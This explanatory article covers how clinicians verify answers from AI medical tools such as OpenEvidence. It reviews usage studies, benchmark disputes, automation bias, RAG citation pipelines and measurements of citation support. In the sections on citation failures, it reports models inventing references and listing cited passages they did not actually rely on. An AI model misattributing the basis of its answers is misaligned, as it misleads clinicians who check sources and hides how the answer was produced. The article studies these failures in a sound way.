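# How clinicians check AI answers: source citations, expert judgement and the evidence on caught errors

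## AI answer tools in medicine and the clinician's role as the check

An AI answer tool answers a clinician's question in prose, usually with cited sources. A doctor, nurse or pharmacist types a question in ordinary language, such as which antibiotic suits a pregnant patient with a kidney infection, and seconds later reads a few paragraphs with links to journal articles and guidelines. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, writes the answer. The clinician uses it as advice and remains responsible for the decision.

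Clinicians make the decisions, so they are also the main safeguard against the wrong answers that every AI answer tool sometimes gives. The companies that sell the tools, the hospitals that allow them and the professional bodies that set standards for doctors all rely on clinicians to notice errors, either from their own knowledge or by opening a cited source and finding that it does not support the answer. How much protection this gives depends partly on what the tools produce, who uses them and what they ask.

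### The tools and what came before them

OpenEvidence is the most widely used of these tools in the United States. Two librarians, Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), reviewed it in *OpenEvidence*. A user can type a long question that includes a patient's details, several conditions and several possible treatments, and get a summary of the research with a linked reference list. The service is free for verified health professionals in the United States and Canada because advertisers fund it. The company has licensing deals with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network, Wiley and Cochrane, among others. Like most tools of this kind, OpenEvidence relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it first searches a document collection, then gives the passages it finds to the model as the basis for an answer.

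UpToDate Expert AI comes from the publisher of UpToDate, a reference work that doctors have consulted for decades. The tool launched in September 2025 and draws its answers from UpToDate's articles, according to Vera Health, a competitor. Clinicians also use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

Many doctors use both medical AI tools and general chatbots. In Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, says he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model for a second opinion. In NOHARM, a study by a network of Stanford and Harvard physicians, one group of doctors could use any resource while working through clinical cases. According to a press release from OpenEvidence (2026), these doctors used its tool in 22.3% of responses and all other outside chatbots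 combined in 19.8%. These figures imply that they consulted no outside chatbot in more than half of their responses. In a survey of hospital physicians conducted independently of the company, Bagla and colleagues (2026) likewise found that doctors used AI mostly to supplement their own decisions and preferred a platform made for medicine.

Clinicians had computerised advice long before LLMs. The most common form is the alert in an electronic health record, which appears when software matches a new prescription to a rule in a fixed list of interactions, allergies or dose limits. The doctor doesn't ask for the alert, but somebody wrote its text in advance, and a pharmacist who doubts it can look up the rule. An AI answer tool instead responds to a doctor's question with new text that nobody has read before.

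Reference works also differ from the new tools in that named authors write each article and declare their interests, and every reader sees the same text until the next revision. Martyniuk and McNeil put one query, about cervical screening in patients aged 18 to 30, to OpenEvidence's long-report mode on 15 April 2026 and again on 13 May. The first report had 13 references and the second had 23. UpToDate's article on the subject had 74, and it listed its authors and the date of its last update. One query proves little about quality, and a shorter, newer list may serve a busy doctor better. But a colleague who repeats the question a month later may get a different answer with different sources. This reduces traceability, the ability to follow each claim in an answer back to the passage it rests on and to reconstruct later what the clinician saw.

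Doctors have accepted this in exchange for speed and flexibility. Infobae's *La herramienta de IA que muchos médicos estadounidenses están utilizando* (2026), citing NBC News, reports that the infectious-disease specialist Paul Sax described OpenEvidence's search as far more flexible than UpToDate's. For some doctors, the tool's role has grown with use. Ben Long, a doctor in Corinth, Mississippi, began by asking it factual questions and told The New York Times that he now regards it as "a consultant, a thought partner". A doctor can check the answer to a factual question against a source, but advice on a particular patient also involves a judgement about how the source applies, which no cited article can confirm.

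### Who asks, and about what

The best evidence on how clinicians use AI comes from OpenEvidence's own logs, which Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues analysed in a paper published in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes the analysis as the first large-scale study of such use. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that the logs held 271 million queries from 952,008 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. Of these clinicians, 556,200 were physicians and the rest were nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The study does not cover pharmacists or ward nurses, who also use AI tools.

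The platform's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and their average number of questions per month rose from 18 to 39.5. That works out to about 28 million questions in June 2026. About 90% of one month's users now return the next, up from roughly 70% in early 2024. Monthly questions rose to more than 42 million in October 2026, according to a *Financial Times* figure cited in Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026).

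Early-career clinicians use the platform most. TechTarget reports 43.4 questions per user per month among those with fewer than ten years in practice and 29.9 among those with twenty or more. Patel and colleagues also compared each physician group's share of use with its share of the workforce; a ratio of 1 would mean use in proportion to the group's size. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) gives ratios of 2.54 for physicians within a decade of graduation and 1.84 for residents and fellows, who are still in specialist training.

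The researchers used an LLM to sort a sample of 38.8 million queries by purpose and subject, according to Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026). Just over half of physicians' queries (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of the total and diagnosis 13.9%. The Swiss physician Jeannot (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, sees a mismatch, since most published evaluations test diagnosis or examination questions. Doctors ask about treatment more often than diagnosis, but it remains largely unknown how reliable the tools are for choosing a treatment or dose.

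Many of the questions were also outside the asker's specialty, from 35% among oncologists and haematologists to 88% among emergency physicians, with surgeons at about 70% and anaesthesiologists at 73%. Physicians mostly looked for studies and guidelines when asking about their own field, and for basic information about diseases and drugs when asking about other fields. The figure for emergency physicians may overstate how often they ask about unfamiliar work, because they may treat a heart attack, a broken hip and a poisoning in one shift, and a question classified as cardiology can be part of their daily work. This explanation applies less to surgeons, though they also manage their patients' diabetes and blood pressure.

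Three of the study's authors are OpenEvidence employees. The company supplied de-identified data but did not fund the work, which had federal funding. Jeannot adds that the JAMA Network, which publishes the journal, licenses content to the platform. These ties are a modest concern for counts of users and questions, which are simple to tally, and a larger one for anything that depends on how the researchers sorted the queries. They would matter most for a claim that the answers were correct or helped patients, which Patel and colleagues did not make.

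Jena concluded from the data that very many physicians use AI in clinical care, and that they often use it where they lack specific expertise. The second conclusion matters for how well they can catch errors. An oncologist who asks about a common chemotherapy drug already has a rough idea of the dose and would notice a tenfold error at once. The same oncologist knows much less about an unfamiliar psychiatric drug and can mistake the error for new information. Jeannot makes the general point that doctors often consult the tool where its answer is hardest for them to check.

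There is a good case for using an answer tool on unfamiliar questions, since it adds little for a specialist who could have answered unaided. Sanjana Vig, an anaesthesiologist, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that she turns to OpenEvidence when a patient has a disease or takes a medication she does not know well. Her likely alternative is a slower search through a textbook or an online reference, which can also mislead. The questions on which the tool helps most therefore tend to be those on which clinicians are least able to spot errors from their own knowledge, so they have to rely more on the cited sources to check the answer.

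### Good answers that are sometimes wrong

Early evaluations of OpenEvidence are mostly small and favourable. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries ran standard searches on ten common conditions and rated about 88% of the results completely or almost entirely accurate. The clinicians were the study's authors and knew which tool they were rating. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a preprint that reviews eleven studies, found no invented citations and reported that the tool performed best on questions that guidelines cover. Accuracy varied in complex cases, and the tool sometimes misread sources it had cited correctly.

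A larger comparison, published in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026, started a public dispute. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better in some assessments, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On HealthBench, a set of open-ended medical conversations, GPT led with 88.0%, while OpenEvidence scored 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%. HealthBench scores are the share of points earned on a marking scheme, not the share of answers that were correct.

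Peer reviewers had already noticed that these two tests are public, so the general models may have been trained on their questions and answers. OpenAI, which makes GPT, also created HealthBench. Oermann's team responded with a third test of 100 questions based on real physicians' queries. Twelve physicians served as judges, and three of them ranked each answer on correctness, clarity, completeness and safety without knowing which system had produced it. The general models came out ahead again. Rodman and the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, neither of whom took part, told Spichak that they found this the most compelling part of the study. Ghassemi cautioned that general models write more fluently and that fluency raises an answer's overall ranking.

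OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and an apology. Its co-founder Daniel Nadler emphasized the contamination problem that the reviewers had raised. The company also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for technical access to its tool to power a competing product and that the paper appeared after it declined. UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that outsiders could not reproduce it and that the study had no rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer. Oermann replied that his group stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the journal required.

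A preprint with the opposite result soon followed. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* relays a report by the news site STAT that OpenEvidence approached a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, within days of the *Nature Medicine* paper. The company supplied the data, paid the physicians who answered the survey and helped plan the data collection. Those physicians scored the specialised tool highest on every measure. The preprint appears to be *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng and colleagues, 2026), which was posted on 27 June, with the questions and analysis plan released for reuse.

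Neither study settles which kind of tool is better. The NYU group allegedly has a commercial interest and used two contaminated tests, while the company whose product won in the preprint supplied the data and paid the raters. Both sides accept that no tool is right every time, which matters more for the clinician's check than the ranking does. The figures are easiest to read for the exam questions, which have a correct answer. On these, the two specialised tools missed at least one in ten and the best general model about one in forty. The error rate on routine questions in practice could be higher or lower. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who prefers OpenEvidence to the general models, told Spichak that it would be "crazy" to follow every recommendation it made for every patient.

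### The human in the loop

Engineers call this arrangement a human in the loop, meaning that a person can accept, change or reject a system's output before it takes effect. The companies present their tools in these terms. OpenEvidence states in its legal notice, according to Infobae, that the service does not replace professional judgement. In its July 2026 press release, the company said its new grading of the quality of cited evidence was done in the open, "where every clinician can see it and judge it for themselves". Professional bodies also hold the clinician responsible. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US bodies that license doctors, declared in a 2024 policy that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" (quoted in Ashoo, 2026, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*).

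The clinician is often the only person checking an AI tool's answers. Stanford Medicine (2026) observed that doctors often bypass their hospitals' IT gatekeepers when they adopt AI tools. Avvenire reports that NYU Langone formally adopted OpenEvidence only after its clinicians were already using it on their own. A hospital that has not examined a tool cannot tell its staff where the tool tends to fail.

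Checking an AI answer demands a lot of the clinician. *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη και Ιατρική Εκπαίδευση* (2026), published by topontiki.gr, summarises a *JAMA* article in which Jesse Burk-Rafel and Robert Wachter call the skill "supervisory reasoning". The doctor assesses the AI's proposal independently, looks for possible inaccuracies, and decides whether to accept it, modify it or gather more clinical data. The emergency physician Kassel Galaty told NBC News that she usually clicks through to the papers behind an answer, according to Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*. Her remarks don't show how many of her colleagues do the same. In the editorial that accompanied the *JAMA* usage study, Rohan Khera, Kirsten Bibbins-Domingo and Joseph Ross warned that a citation is not validation. As Jeannot summarises them, a reference does not guarantee that the tool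 has interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

The best-known way this check fails is through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. A clinician may follow wrong advice, such as a dose that is too high for a patient with failing kidneys, or miss something the advice leaves out. For example, an answer may list four causes of a symptom when the patient has a fifth, which nobody considers because the list looks complete. Omissions are hard to catch through citations because there is no sentence to trace to a source.

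Clinicians can also distrust AI tools too much. A clinician who rejects every answer will never follow a wrong one, but will also miss every correction the tool could have offered. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An experiment that measures only how often clinicians rejected bad advice can't show whether they relied on the tool appropriately, because clinicians who rejected all advice would score perfectly.

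### The safeguard as a chain

It helps to write the safeguard down as a sequence of steps, each with its own chance of failure. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong. Let *k* be the chance that the clinician recognises an error unaided, from existing knowledge. If that fails, let *c* be the chance that the clinician checks the sources, and *d* the chance that such a check exposes the error. A check happens and succeeds with probability *cd*, so an unrecognised error survives this stage with probability 1 − *cd*. The share of all answers that are wrong and get through is then

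*e*(1 − *k*)(1 − *cd*).

The numbers in this example and in the table are invented for illustration. If *e* = 0.10, *k* = 0.5, *c* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.6, then 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The clinician recognises 50 of those at once, checks the sources for 15 of the other 50, and finds the error in 9 of those 15. That leaves 41 wrong answers in 1,000, or 4.1%. The table changes the starting numbers one at a time.

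| Invented case | *e* | *k* | *c* | *d* | Gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4.10% |
| Nobody checks sources | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 5.00% |
| Everybody checks sources | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.00% |
| Every check exposes the error | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 3.50% |
| Question outside the clinician's field | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.56% |
| Half as many wrong answers | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.05% |

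With the starting numbers, citations reduce error only from 5.0% to 4.1%, because *c* times *d* is just 0.18. A campaign to make clinicians open more sources raises *c*, but it achieves little if *d* is low, meaning that clinicians who open an article rarely notice that it does not support the claim. The row for a question outside the clinician's field lowers only *k*. In practice *d* may fall too, since reading a paper critically also takes knowledge of its subject, while *c* may rise if clinicians know that the subject is unfamiliar to them.

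The formula counts trivial and lethal errors alike, and it ignores right answers that the clinician wrongly rejects. It also assumes that the steps are independent, which may be false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the wrong answers reach careful experts with *k* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5, and half reach hurried novices with *k* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.1. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.3, but 4.46% of answers now become undetected errors instead of 4.10%, because the people least likely to recognise an error are also the least likely to check. If the two values of *c* were swapped, so that novices checked more often than experts, the figure would fall to 3.74%. The steps are also not independent when the clinician and the model share an error, such as an outdated rule, because *k* is then lowest on the questions the model gets wrong. A number from an experiment that measures only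 one step, with its own clinicians and cases, therefore cannot safely be multiplied with numbers from other experiments.

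## How an AI answer gets its citations, and how often they support it

A clinician who opens a cited source can catch an error only if the source contradicts the claim or doesn't contain it. Whether it does depends a good deal on how the tool attached the source. An LLM can write references from memory, as it writes the rest of its text. It can also cite passages that a search has given it, or write the answer first and have a later search find passages that match each sentence.

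References that a model gives from memory are the least reliable. A model produces words that are likely to follow one another, so it can give a plausible author, title and journal that may not belong to any real article. In *MedCite*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked three models to cite from memory while answering biomedical questions. The two smaller models gave references that were wrong, invented or badly formatted. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, formatted its references properly, but all of them dated from before 2018.

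### Searching first: the CORA pipeline

An AI tool that uses RAG searches for sources before it writes an answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps for one such tool, the dermatology assistant CORA. The researchers built CORA for an experiment on physicians' decisions, using a model that a clinic could run on its own computers.

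CORA has three collections to search: 72 European guidelines, a standard textbook, and 7,936 case reports from 2004 to 2024. Before any question arrives, software cuts the text into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system converts the question in the same way and ranks the passages by how close they lie to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector **q** and a passage's vector **p**:

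sim(**q**, **p**) = (**q** · **p**) / (|**q**| |**p**|).

A value near 1 means the two texts are close in meaning, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. CORA then goes through six steps.

1. **Planning.** An LLM, the orchestrator, picks the collections to search and can split the question into two or three narrower ones. For a rash in pregnancy, it might search separately for the treatment and for the treatment's safety in pregnancy.
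2. **Search.** The system retrieves the 50 passages closest to the query.
3. **Judging sufficiency.** The orchestrator reads the passages and returns a verdict of sufficient or insufficient. If the verdict is insufficient, it also states what is missing.
4. **Repeating.** The orchestrator rewrites the query to target the gap and searches again, for up to three rounds in all.
5. **Reranking.** The system pools the passages from every round and removes duplicates. A second model puts them in a new order, and the top 10 go forward.
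6. **Answering.** The answering model receives the 10 passages, each with a number. Its instructions are to use only these passages and to list the numbers of those it used, which become the citations.

The orchestrator rated the evidence sufficient for only 2,207 of 4,855 exam-style questions (45.5%) and 437 of 998 questions that the researchers made from recent case reports (43.8%). Chanda and colleagues measured accuracy only on these questions, so their results describe CORA when its library holds relevant evidence. A tool in daily use also has to handle the other questions. It can decline them or answer from passages it has rated inadequate, and those answers would still carry citations.

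The benefit of searching depends on what the model already knew. On the exam-style questions, GPT-5 was right 92.7% of the time without passages and 93.0% with them. The gains were larger on the case reports, which were published after every model's training had ended. GPT-5 rose from 77.1% to 80.5%, and Llama 4, an open model from Meta, from 51.3% to 62.2%. This is a good argument for RAG in medicine, where doctors often need evidence newer than the model's training data.

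CORA's task was simpler than a commercial tool's in one respect, because for the exam-style questions it returned only the letter of an answer option and a list of passages. A tool that writes several paragraphs must also match passages to sentences, and it can get any of those matches wrong.

### Citations added after the answer

A developer can instead have software search for sources after the model has written its answer. The software uses each sentence as a query and cites the closest passages it finds. Wang and colleagues compared this method with citing during writing, and with a combination they call MedCite. In MedCite, the model writes from retrieved passages and cites them as it writes, then a second search looks for further support for each statement. The table gives their results for GPT-4o on BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions with expert answers. An automated judge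 scored the citation support.

| When GPT-4o cited | Correct yes/no answers | Statements with full support | Citations that gave support |
|---|---|---|---|
| While writing, from passages found beforehand | 92.6% | 53.9% | 57.3% |
| After writing an answer without a search | 87.7% | 79.6% | 81.0% |
| While writing, then again after a second search | 92.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |

Answers with citations added afterwards had better citations but were less often correct. A search based on a finished sentence tends to find text that resembles it, even though the model wrote the sentence without any retrieved evidence. The difference in accuracy was much larger on a second set of questions, where 50.6% of answers were correct when citations were added afterwards, compared with 75.6% when the model searched first and cited while writing. The combined method kept the accuracy of searching first and improved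 the citations, but required more searching.

Adding citations after an answer is written has another weakness, which these scores don't measure. A search for text that matches a sentence may return the one paper that agrees with it, even if nine others contradict it. The citation then shows that some source agrees with the sentence, but not where the sentence came from or what the other nine papers found.

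Developers can also settle the citations first and have the model write its answer only from those. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient’s Information Needs related to Clinical Course* tested all three orders on questions about patients' hospital notes.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Atomic fact-checking adds a step that reviews the model's draft before the reader sees it. An atomic fact is the smallest piece of an answer that someone could check on its own, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer". Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking*, developed a version for cancer guidelines in Munich.

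Their system first drafts an answer by ordinary RAG and splits it into atomic facts, typically about seven. It runs a new search for each fact, because a passage that suits the whole question may not contain a detail such as a dose. It retrieves the seven guideline passages closest to the fact and has an LLM label the fact true or false against them. The LLM rewrites any fact labelled false and checks it again, up to three times. Finally, it rewrites the whole answer with the corrected facts.

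The method flagged 78% of the false facts on the questions that the team used to tune the system, and between 44% and 52% on three other sets. On those three sets, 86% to 100% of the facts it flagged were false. False facts were rare, so these percentages rest on small numbers. The 78% comes from roughly 34 false facts among 428.

Reviewers compared each final answer with its first draft. Between 10% and 40% of answers improved, depending on the question set, and up to 8% got worse, because the new search had found less relevant passages or the rewriting had introduced an error. The abstract reports "a 40% improvement in overall answer quality", but 40% is the share of answers that improved in the best of the four question sets, which came from real tumour-board cases. A single medically trained scientist, supervised by a physician, reviewed that set.

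The process links each fact to a passage, but it uses about ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) as drafting the answer alone. The answers cost more and take longer, which matters to a doctor between patients. The best linking method ranked the right passage first in 75% of cases and among its top three in 91.9%.

This kind of fact-checking tests whether an answer agrees with the guidelines in the library, so it cannot catch errors in the guidelines themselves. It also misses whatever the draft leaves out, as does a reader who follows the citations.

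### How citations fail

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and intended action. An ordinary reference list mainly helps answer the first. The common failures differ in which question they affect and in how easily a clinician can spot them.

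Chatbots became known for inventing references within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and AI systems still do it. In *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, Shi tested six AI systems that write medical research papers and found invented references at rates from 2.9% to 36.8%. Search-based tools largely avoid the problem because they cite documents they hold. However, invented references have begun to enter the published literature, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. It reports an audit in which review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabrication than other papers. A search-based tool can therefore cite a real review that relies on a nonexistent paper.

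A clinician can discover an invented reference by clicking on it, but has to read the article to discover that a real reference does not support the claim. *Med-V1* (2026), which introduces small models for checking biomedical citations, distinguishes between these two problems. Its software first tries to match each citation to an article in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and counts the citation as invented if there is no match. A model then scores how well each matched article supports the claim, from −2 to +2, and only +1 and +2 count as support.

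Many of these unsupported claims cite a source that is on the right subject but does not establish the point. Searching by meaning compares vectors that reflect subject matter more than logic, so two sentences that differ only in the word "not" can have very similar vectors. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model had written that chlorotoxin, a component of scorpion venom, is a type of peptide, and the search returned a document about calitoxin, a different toxin with a similar name. In their tests, 77.5% of statements were fully supported when the search matched exact words, compared with 65.9% when it matched meaning.

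In clinical practice, a citation can look convincing because it matches the topic of a claim, even if it doesn't support the claim. For example, an answer may recommend halving a drug's dose in kidney failure and cite a trial that tested the drug in patients with kidney failure but never compared doses. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the claim look verifiable.

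Even a source that fully supports a claim may be out of date. Suppose that 30 older papers recommend a treatment and one large trial then shows that it is harmful. If all 31 passages match the question equally well and a system keeps 10 of them at random, the trial has a 10/31 (32%) chance of reaching the model. Real systems do not choose at random, and developers can give more weight to recent or stronger evidence. But a system that ranks only by similarity does not favour the trial over the papers it refutes, and if the trial is included, the other nine passages still recommend the treatment. A clinician who opens the citations then finds many papers in favour of it. Wang and colleagues describe the refutation of older studies as an unsolved problem for citation systems, though they did not measure how often it occurs.

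In the last kind of failure, the model cites a passage it did not rely on. CORA's answering model lists passages as used, but none of the six steps tests whether the list is true. GPT-5 could answer 92.7% of the exam-style questions without any passages, so it did not need the source it cited for most of them. An engineer could test reliance by deleting the cited passage and running the question again. If the answer stays the same, the model probably had another basis for it, such as a different passage or its training.

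Whether the model used the passage it cites may not matter much to a doctor with a patient waiting, since a passage that supports the claim is useful either way. It matters more when a hospital investigates an error. If a model learned an outdated dose in training and cited a current guideline for it, correcting the document library will not correct the dose.

### Two formulas and a small example

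Measuring these failures requires a decision about what to count. Statement-level support is the share of an answer's statements that have backing from at least one cited source:

statement-level support = statements that at least one source supports / all statements.

Citation precision is the share of citations that do their job:

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations.

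Take an invented answer about a blood-pressure drug, with four statements and six citations.

| Statement | Citations | Citations that support it |
|---|---|---|
| The drug lowers blood pressure | 2 | 2 |
| The starting dose is 5 mg | 1 | 1 |
| Halve the dose in kidney failure | 2 | 0 |
| Cough is a common side effect | 1 | 1 |

Three of the four statements have support, so statement-level support is 75%. Four of the six citations support their statement, so precision is 67%. If the tool dropped the other two citations, precision would rise to 100% while statement-level support stayed at 75%. This would help the reader, who could easily see that the kidney advice has no source. If the tool instead added ten good citations to the first statement, precision would rise to 14 out of 16, or 88%, but the kidney advice would still appear to have a source.

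Researchers also report response-level support, the share of answers in which every statement is supported. The invented answer fails because one sentence lacks support. The measure is strict, but a single wrong dose can harm a patient.

Definitions vary between studies. Wang and colleagues read all of a statement's citations together, so a sentence that takes its dose from one paper and its duration from another can count as fully supported. They also count a citation as precise if it supports part of the statement. Some judgements need medical knowledge. In one of their examples, a paper on troponin supports the claim that cardiac injury is common in critical cases of COVID-19, but a reader can see this only by knowing that raised troponin in the blood is a sign of cardiac injury.

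None of these formulas measures whether a statement is true, since a correct statement can lack support and the 30 outdated papers can fully support a wrong one.

### SourceCheckup

The best-known measurements of how often citations support AI answers come from SourceCheckup, an automated pipeline developed by a team based mainly at Stanford. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it to test seven models in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, published in *Nature Communications* that April. Their earlier preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), described the method using five models and a different set of questions.

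For the preprint, the team collected 1,200 web pages, 400 each from the Mayo Clinic's patient information, UpToDate and Reddit's forum for medical questions. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page, and the models being tested answered the questions and listed web sources. GPT-4 split each answer into single statements, so a sentence giving one percentage for men and another for women became two statements. Software downloaded the linked pages, and GPT-4 compared every statement with every source. A statement counted as supported if any of the answer's sources contained the evidence for it, even if the model had cited that source for a different sentence.

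The method relies on GPT-4 to judge the pairs. Three doctors also judged 284 of them, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors about as often as the doctors agreed with one another (81% to 88% of cases, compared with 83% to 88%).

Wang and colleagues had a less favourable result with a newer judge, GPT-4o. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On whether citations fully supported a statement, kappa was 0.41 between GPT-4o and medical experts, and 0.83 between the experts themselves. The two studies used different material, so this result does not refute the 88%, but it is a reason to treat small differences between models with caution.

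The preprint's results for each model were as follows.

| Model | Links that worked | Statement-level support | Response-level support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 without search | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

The four models without web search cited from memory, and between 31% and 59% of their links were dead. The team found old copies in an internet archive for at most 6.5% of a sample of the dead links, so most of those pages had probably never existed. Web search almost removed this problem, but about 30% of GPT-4's statements still lacked support. Doctors reviewed 110 of the pairs that the judge had marked as unsupported in GPT-4's answers with search and agreed that 105 were unsupported, so the judge's mistakes in flagging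 statements explain little of the 30%. The doctors did not review statements that the judge had marked as supported, so the true share may have been higher.

The unsupported statements from GPT-4 with search were concentrated in some of its answers. It wrote about 6.2 statements per answer. If each had independently had a 69.4% chance of support, only about 10% of answers would have been fully supported (0.694 to the power of 6.2), but 54.3% were. One reason is that GPT-4 gave no sources in over 20% of its answers, although the prompt asked for them. If that share was exactly 20% and those answers were of ordinary length, about 87% of statements in the answers with sources were supported, and about 68% of those answers were fully supported. These figures are better than the overall ones, and readers can at least see when an answer has no sources.

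Response-level support also varied with the kind of question. For GPT-4 with search, it was close to 80% on questions from the Mayo Clinic's pages and around 30% on those from Reddit, which were more open-ended. Answers to questions from UpToDate were harder to support than answers to the Mayo Clinic questions. Doctors' questions are probably closer to UpToDate's in technical detail, and those about a particular patient can be as open-ended as Reddit's.

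The journal article used 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. It reported that between 50% and 90% of answers lacked full support, depending on the model. For GPT-4o with web search, the article's most prominent example, about 30% of statements lacked support and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported. These numbers still circulate, but they are out of date. The team collected the preprint's answers in January 2024, and several newer models have since followed. The figures show that a working link is weak evidence of support, but they don't measure the error rate of a tool that a clinician uses in late 2026.

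### Measurements from 2026

OpenEvidence rarely, if ever, cites sources that don't exist. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, put 150 standard prompts to the tool and examined all 4,979 references in its answers. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most references were recent and came from high-impact journals. When a sample of *n* references contains no fabricated ones, a rule of thumb puts the true rate of fabrication below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Here that is 0.06%, or about one reference in 1,700. The rule assumes that the references are independent, but those within the same answer are not fully independent.

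Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims, so their audit does not address a problem earlier reviewers had noticed: OpenEvidence sometimes misreads papers it has cited correctly. The answers averaged 33 references each, far more than a doctor could open during a consultation.

General models with web search still make many reference errors. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a preprint in which Shin and colleagues had three models write 270 cardiology reviews and checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. The share of problematic references was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 77% of the errors, the PubMed number was valid but belonged to a different article. Only 0.6% of the errors were entirely invented references.

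A citation with the wrong number is a simpler fault than a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't contain, which is how Yesil Science presents the problem. A clinician who follows the link sees at once that the title is different, but can't tell from the title alone that a paper on the right topic doesn't support the claim. Software can also catch wrong numbers before anyone reads the answer. In a test on 270 references, an LLM-based checking method found 60 of the 62 problematic ones.

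*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* used a stricter count and found a worse result. It compared references with their PubMed records on questions from orthopaedic guidelines, and only 49.34% were correct in every detail. A small typing error counted as much as a wrong article, and a single medical student graded each response. The study also did not check whether the cited articles supported the answers, and it describes 49.34% as an upper limit on the share of citations that were reliable.

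It helps to combine the two kinds of failure. Let *f* be the share of references that lead nowhere or to the wrong article, and *h* the share of the remaining references whose text does not support the claim. The share that a clinician can use to verify the answer is then

(1 − *f*)(1 − *h*).

For OpenEvidence, *f* is close to zero, so the share of its references that are usable depends almost entirely on *h*, which the audit did not measure. If *h* were, hypothetically, 0.30, about 70% of its references would be usable. A tool with *f* = 0.115 and a hypothetical *h* of 0.10 would reach about 80%, even though its reference list looks worse.

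Chanda and colleagues' study had physicians judge directly whether sources supported answers, with three physicians rating each of 192 questions that CORA had answered using the open model Llama-4 Scout. They judged 60.6% of the individual sources supportive (CORA's citation precision). For 80.2% of the questions, at least two of the three physicians found at least one supportive source. About four in ten citations did not support the answer, even though the conditions were favourable. The sources came from guidelines and a textbook, and the questions were exam-type ones for which CORA had classified its evidence as sufficient.

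Support was loosely associated with correctness. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions with a supportive citation and on 65.8% of those without one. These percentages imply 24 wrong answers, 11 of which had a citation that most raters judged supportive. A source cannot truly establish a wrong answer, so in these 11 cases physicians perceived support in a passage that did not prove the answer.

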